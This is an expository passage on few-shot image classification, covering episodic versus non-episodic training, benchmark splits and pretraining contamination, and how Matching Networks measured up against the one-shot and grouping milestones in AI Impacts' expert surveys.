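*A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) had already advised taking benchmark results "with a grain of salt", after simple fine-tuning proved comparable to or better than more elaborate methods. Its fine-tuning was transductive, meaning it also used the unlabelled queries to adjust the network. A system that must classify each query separately has less information, so the two kinds of score shouldn't be ranked together.

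### Whether training has to match testing

Laenen and Bertinetto tested the principle behind episodes on Matching Networks and prototypical networks. They chose these two because their weights stay fixed at test time, which made it possible to remove the episodes while changing almost nothing else.

Their objection starts with the number of image pairs that the loss compares. A training episode with 20 categories, each with 5 support images and 15 queries, contains 400 images. The loss compares only pairs made up of one query and one support image. It therefore uses 20 × 5 × 15 = 1,500 of the 20 × 190 = 3,800 pairs from the same category. It also uses 28,500 of the 76,000 pairs from different categories, so more than 60% of all available pairs are left out.

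The alternative is the 2004 method of neighbourhood component analysis, applied to a deep network's embeddings. Every image in an ordinary random batch acts as a query, and all the others act as its support set:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The fraction is the share of the softmax weight that falls on images of the right category, so the loss is small when neighbours share a label. Models trained with this loss scored 62.6% on one-shot miniImageNet tasks, against 60.8% for Matching Networks with the best episodes Laenen and Bertinetto found. They trained each model three times and tested it on 30,000 tasks in total, which reduces the error margin to 0.12 points. The 1.8-point difference is well above that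 margin, but small compared with the effect of the backbone.

They also discarded comparisons at random from the non-episodic version, which lowered its accuracy. Episodic methods scored about as well as this version did with the same number of comparisons, which suggests that making episodes resemble the test helped very little.

The settings that worked best support the same point. Matching Networks reached the 60.8% in tests with five categories and one support image each, after training on episodes with 32 categories and five support images each, so neither number matched between training and testing. Snell and colleagues had advised keeping at least the number of examples per category the same in both.

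Chen and colleagues also tested the opposite mismatch, training on 5-way episodes and testing on 20-way tasks with five examples per category. Their figures give little support to their suggestion that meta-learning methods suffer from this mismatch because they were trained only on the easier task. With a ResNet-18, the accuracy of Matching Networks fell by 32.1 points between 5-way and 20-way tests, and that of the plain baseline, which was not trained on 5-way episodes, fell by 32.2. Prototypical networks fell by 28.7 points. Only Baseline++ had a clearly smaller drop, of 24.8 points.

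So the strict version of the 2016 principle is wrong for this family of methods. Laenen and Bertinetto did not test FCE, or methods such as MAML that adapt to each task. Episodes could matter more there, because they would also train the adaptation.

### The case for meta-learning

Some of the best evidence in favour comes from Chen and colleagues themselves. They ran the same six methods on CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, training on some species and testing on others. In one-shot tasks with a ResNet-18, Matching Networks scored 73.5%, the plain baseline 65.5% and Baseline++ 67.0%. Every training episode consisted of birds that look alike, which comes close to the experiment with similar categories that Vinyals and colleagues had left for later.

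Training in episodes also helped with one-shot tasks on handwritten characters. Chen and colleagues trained networks on Omniglot without its Latin letters, then tested them on digits and Latin letters from another dataset. Matching Networks scored 72.7% and the plain baseline 63.9%. They attributed the baseline's weakness to overfitting, since neither method used data augmentation in this test. With five examples per class, the gap shrank to under two points.

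The result reverses when the new categories are very different from the old. When models trained on miniImageNet were tested on birds in 5-shot tasks, the plain baseline reached 65.6% and Matching Networks 53.1%. Training a new final layer on the support set improved Matching Networks significantly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had lacked a way to adapt, and they recommend that meta-learning include training in adaptation itself.

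FEAT, a second reply, adapts the embeddings to each support set. It scores 66.8%, 2 points higher than Tian and colleagues' distilled classifier with the same type of backbone. But the two groups used different training recipes, and differences in recipe alone have changed scores by more than 2 points.

### Harder splits

miniImageNet's categories are divided between training and testing at random, so a test category may be closely related to some of the training ones. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, proposed a larger alternative, tieredImageNet, with 608 ImageNet categories and 779,165 images. It sorts the categories into 34 broad groups and assigns 20 whole groups to training, 6 to validation and 8 to testing. *Meta-Learning with Latent Embedding Optimization* (2018), which introduced LEO, repeats the argument that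 this kind of split is more challenging and more realistic.

Scores are higher on tieredImageNet than on miniImageNet. In one-shot tasks, the plain classifier of Tian and colleagues gets 69.7% on tieredImageNet and 62.0% on miniImageNet, and the tuned Matching Networks of Laenen and Bertinetto get 66.5% and 60.8%. The likely reason is that tieredImageNet has 351 training categories instead of 64, which more than makes up for the greater distance between its training and test categories. Accuracy on new categories depends heavily on how many categories the network was trained on, so a percentage from one benchmark can't be carried over to another.

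Meta-Dataset combines several existing image datasets to test methods on more than one kind of picture. Tian and colleagues report that their distilled classifier beat the previous best results on it by more than 7% on average, a larger margin than on the ImageNet-based tests.

### Pretrained networks and categories that are no longer new

The scores discussed so far all come from networks trained only on the benchmark's own training categories. *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) dropped that restriction. Its recipe starts with a network pretrained on a large external dataset, trains it further as a prototypical network, and fine-tunes it at test time if the new pictures are of a different kind. The study found that the pretraining data and the architecture affected accuracy most, and that this simple recipe was very competitive on four benchmarks.

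External data makes miniImageNet scores hard to interpret because all 100 of the benchmark's categories come from ImageNet, a common source of pretraining data. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already learned from hundreds of pictures of each of the 20 "new" categories, possibly including the test pictures themselves. In the 2016 dog tests, having the breeds in its training data raised Inception's accuracy from about 60% to about 99%. A pretrained network's high score on miniImageNet could therefore come from fast learning or from what it learned in pretraining.

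Pretraining without labels reduces the problem but does not remove it. The network doesn't learn the category names, but it may still learn to group the pictures, which is most of what a 5-way task requires. Pretraining on captioned pictures from the web is a bigger problem, because the captions can also give the network the names.

The cleanest way to keep the test valid is to follow the original rule and train from scratch on the 64 permitted categories, but this rules out the strongest available backbones. Moving to tieredImageNet does not help, because its categories also come from ImageNet. Test pictures from another domain, as in the bird experiment, are a better choice, provided someone checks the pretraining data for them. *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* reports that fine-tuning is important specifically when the test pictures differ from the training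 ones, but that its fine-tuning requires a lot of computation at test time.

### Learning an invented name from a prompt

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) adapted miniImageNet to test models that handle both pictures and text. Its system, Frozen, joins an image network to a language model whose weights stay fixed. In Open-Ended miniImageNet, the prompt shows pictures with invented names for what they contain, followed by a new picture, and the model must write the correct name. The prompt serves as the support set, and no weights change. A companion test, Real-Name miniImageNet, uses the ordinary names.

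The task resembles the one used to test Matching Networks, except that the model must write the name itself. Inventing the names removes part of the contamination problem, because the model can't have learned beforehand which name goes with which picture and has to use the prompt to answer correctly. It may already be able to tell the categories apart, however, so the test measures how quickly it attaches new names to them.

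Frozen managed this only to a degree. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* calls the system a proof of concept, far less accurate than systems trained on the full data for the same tasks, and offers its results as a baseline for later models.

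## The one-shot learning milestone in the expert surveys

On miniImageNet, one-shot learning means choosing among a handful of categories. AI Impacts defined it more broadly when it asked researchers to forecast the ability, and it was still collecting answers when the Matching Networks preprint came out.

### The surveys and the question

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 researchers answered the first survey, 21% of the 1,634 contacted. All had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The rerun, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), drew 738 responses (17%) from authors at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes a third round in October 2023, which drew 2,778 responses (15%) from authors at six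 venues. Authors from the four added venues gave similar forecasts to the rest.

Each respondent got four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32 (39 in 2023), so only a fraction of them considered any one task. The one-shot item had 32 respondents in 2016, and each item had about 250 in 2023.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the milestone's full wording. After seeing one labelled image of a new object, a system must recognise that object in real-world scenes as well as a typical human can, "including in a wide variety of settings". For example, it might see a single picture of a platypus and then recognise platypuses in nature photos. The system may train on labelled images of other objects. Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be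 feasible before any lab has tried it.

A note under the question says that deep networks "often need hundreds of examples" but that there is some work on one-shot learning. For classification, it cites Koch's siamese networks and not Matching Networks, because the Matching Networks preprint came out later, on 13 June 2016. The heading of AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* appears to date the final version to 17 May. Respondents completed the survey between 3 May and 28 June, so only those who answered in the last two weeks could have read the preprint first.

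The organisers kept the note in 2022 and 2023, still beginning with "Currently", though they revised some of the others. In 2016 they wrote that certain Atari games "have posed problems" for an early game-playing network, and in the 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts they changed this to "initially posed problems". The one-shot note still described the field as it was in 2016, which may have nudged later respondents towards later dates.

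### What the researchers forecast

Half the respondents said how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. These are the 2016 medians for the one-shot item and for a related item on grouping images:

| Task | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years |
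|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Grouping | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 50% | 75% | 99% |

The two versions of the question are logically equivalent, but the answers differ widely. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance on the one-shot milestone by 2024, and a straight line between their 50% and 90% points gives about 57% by 2026. Respondents who gave probabilities put the chance by 2026 at only 25%, and the same kind of interpolation puts their 50% date around 2033.

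Both 2024 and 2026 have arrived, but the outcome can't do much to discredit either group. The first group gave even odds that the milestone would not be feasible in 2024, and the second gave a one in four chance that it would be feasible in 2026. Each median also comes from only about 16 people.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues saw the same effect of wording in all their forecasting questions and found no clear guidance on which version is more accurate, so they combined the two. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The result gave a 50% chance of reaching the one-shot learning milestone within 9.4 years, or by late 2025.

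Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 survey medians with those from 2022. The date by which respondents gave one-shot learning a 50% chance moved from 2024 to 2027, so the expected wait fell only from eight years to five, although six years had passed. The median shift across all 32 tasks was also three years. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a distance that sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem, whatever the year. If so, the 2024 date was never a very precise estimate.

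For 2023, Grace and colleagues again combined both versions of the question. They plot the even-odds year for each task but don't give the exact figure. The one-shot milestone falls within ten years of the survey, so by 2033, and is the 21st soonest of the 39 tasks. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average wait for one-shot learning, with extreme answers trimmed, was 1.2 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48), and anyone who expected the same date in both years would have given a wait about a year shorter in 2023.

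### Matching Networks against the milestone

The 2016 experiments satisfy some of the milestone's conditions and leave others untested:

| Condition | Matching Networks in 2016 |
|---|---|
| One labelled image of the new object | Yes, in the 1-shot tasks |
| Training on other objects allowed | Yes, on 80 categories (miniImageNet) or 882 (full ImageNet) |
| Recognition in real-world scenes | Partly: real photographs, but a choice among five categories |
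| A wide variety of settings | No separate test |
| As well as a typical human | No human comparison |

The 5-way task differs from the milestone on the first condition. In a 5-way task, the system gets one picture of the right category and one of each wrong category. Someone looking for platypuses in nature photos has only the platypus picture, with no list of the other animals that might turn up, and most of the photos will not contain a platypus. The system therefore has to be able to answer "none of these". A Matching Network can't, because its probabilities always sum to one over the categories in the support set, so it would have to assign a photo of a beaver to one of its five categories even if none of them is beaver.

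False alarms matter a great deal when the object is rare. Suppose 10 photos out of 1,000 show a platypus, and a system correctly judges 93% of the photos with a platypus and 93% of those without. It finds about 9 of the 10 but also flags about 69 other photos, so only about 12% of the flagged photos show a platypus. The 93% here is an illustration. The 93.2% that Vinyals and colleagues reported on full ImageNet is forced-choice accuracy, which can't be converted into a false alarm rate.

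The test with 507 categories came closer to the survey's scenario. *Low Shot Visual Recognition* (Hariharan, 2017) describes it as meant to simulate a learner "deployed in the wild" that keeps meeting new concepts. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, it mixes old and new categories, which also shows whether a method gets better at new categories by getting worse at old ones. But every picture still belongs to one of the listed categories.

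The condition about settings is harder to judge. ImageNet photographs vary in background, lighting and viewpoint, so a high score requires some tolerance of all three, but Vinyals and colleagues did not vary the settings deliberately. The support image and the query also come from the same collection, whose pictures mostly feature the object they are labelled with. In a nature photo, by contrast, the platypus might be a small shape at the edge of a river, and at miniImageNet's width of 84 pixels it would be too small to see.

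The survey gives no percentage for the human standard, so someone would have to measure a typical person's accuracy on the same photos. A score of 46.6% with five options looks far below what a person would manage, though people might also do worse than usual on such small pictures. A score of 93.2% could be above or below a typical person's, since some of the remaining errors may come from support images that would mislead a person too.

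In June 2016, Matching Networks worked from the input described in the milestone, one labelled image plus training on other classes, but its task was much easier than the one in the survey.

### Grouping unseen objects

The survey's item on grouping is closer to what Vinyals and colleagues did. It describes a system that can "correctly group images of previously unseen objects into classes" after training on a similar labelled dataset with completely different classes. The classes should resemble those of ImageNet. The item does not mention real-world scenes or human performance.

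It is unclear whether the system gets any labelled examples of the new classes. If it gets none, the task is clustering, in which the system has to sort unlabelled pictures into groups, perhaps without knowing how many groups there are. If it gets a few, the task is few-shot classification, as on miniImageNet.

The word "group" suggests clustering, as does the lack of any mention of labelled examples, since the one-shot item specifies a single labelled image. But the short title that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the ambiguous item begins "Classify unseen objects into categories", and the item divides ImageNet-like classes between training and testing, as few-shot benchmarks do. Each respondent received four random tasks out of 32, so only about one in 80 would have seen both items and been able to compare them. Some respondents probably forecast clustering and others few-shot classification.

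On the few-shot reading, Matching Networks came close to the milestone, and arguably reached it, while the survey was still open. Whether the 93.2% accuracy on full ImageNet counts depends on how strictly one reads "correctly" and "completely". The milestone sets no accuracy threshold for "correctly". The random split did not ensure that the classes were "completely" different, and the dog experiment, where accuracy was 58.8%, fits that requirement better.

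If the milestone is read as a clustering task, the 2016 paper reports no result for it, because equation 1 needs labels. Vinyals and colleagues could have run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the embeddings alone, but they did not. The high ImageNet score suggests that this would have worked fairly well for random categories, because pictures of the same kind evidently lay close together. It would probably have failed on dog breeds.

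### The 2023 gradings

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reviewed the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and judged that 10 had been achieved by February 2023, including grouping but not one-shot learning. Alexander's list from the same year gives the same verdicts on these two tasks and dates the grouping milestone to 2021. The two had discussed their verdicts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

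Alexander gives these two verdicts in a table, and Levermore put his reasons for each task in a separate appendix. The wording of the items suggests a likely explanation for the verdicts, at least on the few-shot reading. By 2021, networks had long been able to sort images from new ImageNet categories with good accuracy, which is all the grouping item requires. The one-shot item also requires real scenes and human-level performance, and a benchmark score can't establish either.

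Both graders warn that their judgments are subjective, and Levermore's 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved runs from 7 to 15. The survey asked whether a leading lab could do a task within a year, but Levermore counted a task only if a lab had publicly done it, which he acknowledges is a stricter standard. The difference matters particularly for one-shot learning, because a lab would have needed to run an unusual experiment with human participants to demonstrate the milestone as worded. His "false" may therefore mean only that no lab had shown the ability.

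The one-shot milestone was still unmet in early 2023, which was in line with the forecasts. Levermore looked at what the experts had expected within 5.5 years of the survey, to allow for the year a lab would need. The experts had given one-shot learning a 10% chance of being feasible within 4.5 years and a 50% chance within 8 years. They had expected the grouping milestone to be feasible by the 5.5-year point, giving it a more than 50% chance by then and a 90% chance a year later.

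Alexander takes the grouping item as a sign that the later forecasters didn't know the state of their own field. In 2022 their median date for it was 2025, four years after he thinks it was achieved. The complaint is fair if they read the item as few-shot classification. But they may have been forecasting a harder task if they had in mind clustering without labels, and perhaps without a known number of groups. The 2023 survey did not settle which reading forecasters used. Its organisers repeated every task from 2016, whether or not they thought it had already been achieved, and the forecasts for grouping barely changed (p = 0.81).

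### Why a platypus is no longer a test

Neither grading covers the models of 2025 and 2026, and the survey's platypus example can't be used to update them. That example suited the networks of 2016, which learned from a fixed list of labelled categories, so they had not learned what a platypus was if it wasn't on the list. The captioned web pictures used to pretrain newer models almost certainly include many platypuses. If such a model finds a platypus in a river scene after seeing one reference picture, its success may not depend on that picture.

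Testers could expose this by giving the model the same scenes twice, once with the reference picture and once with only the word "platypus". If accuracy is the same both times, the model has learned nothing from the picture. Replacing "platypus" with an invented name, as in Open-Ended miniImageNet, would not fix the test, because the model would still be able to tell a platypus from an otter.

A valid test therefore needs an object that is missing from the training data. A lab could remove every platypus from its data and retrain, but that would be very expensive. It is cheaper to use things that did not exist when the data was collected, such as a newly released product or an object made for the test. Personal belongings are another option, but they test a slightly different ability. Finding a particular mug in photos of different kitchens means recognising an individual object, whereas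 the platypus example means recognising a kind of animal whose members vary. The survey's phrase "a new object" covers both, and a system could be good at one and poor at the other.

Many of the scenes must also leave out the object, and some must include things that look like it, or the test becomes a forced choice again. People must take the test under the same conditions, with an object that is new to them as well, because an adult who has seen platypuses on television has the same unfair advantage as the model.

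Running such a test on the best models of 2024, where they are still available, and on those of 2026 could properly check both 2016 forecasts. If a model did as well as a typical person, that would mean the milestone was feasible by that model's year. A failure would be less conclusive, because the survey question was about what a leading lab could build in a year of trying, and a lab that trained a model for this task might do better than a general-purpose model.
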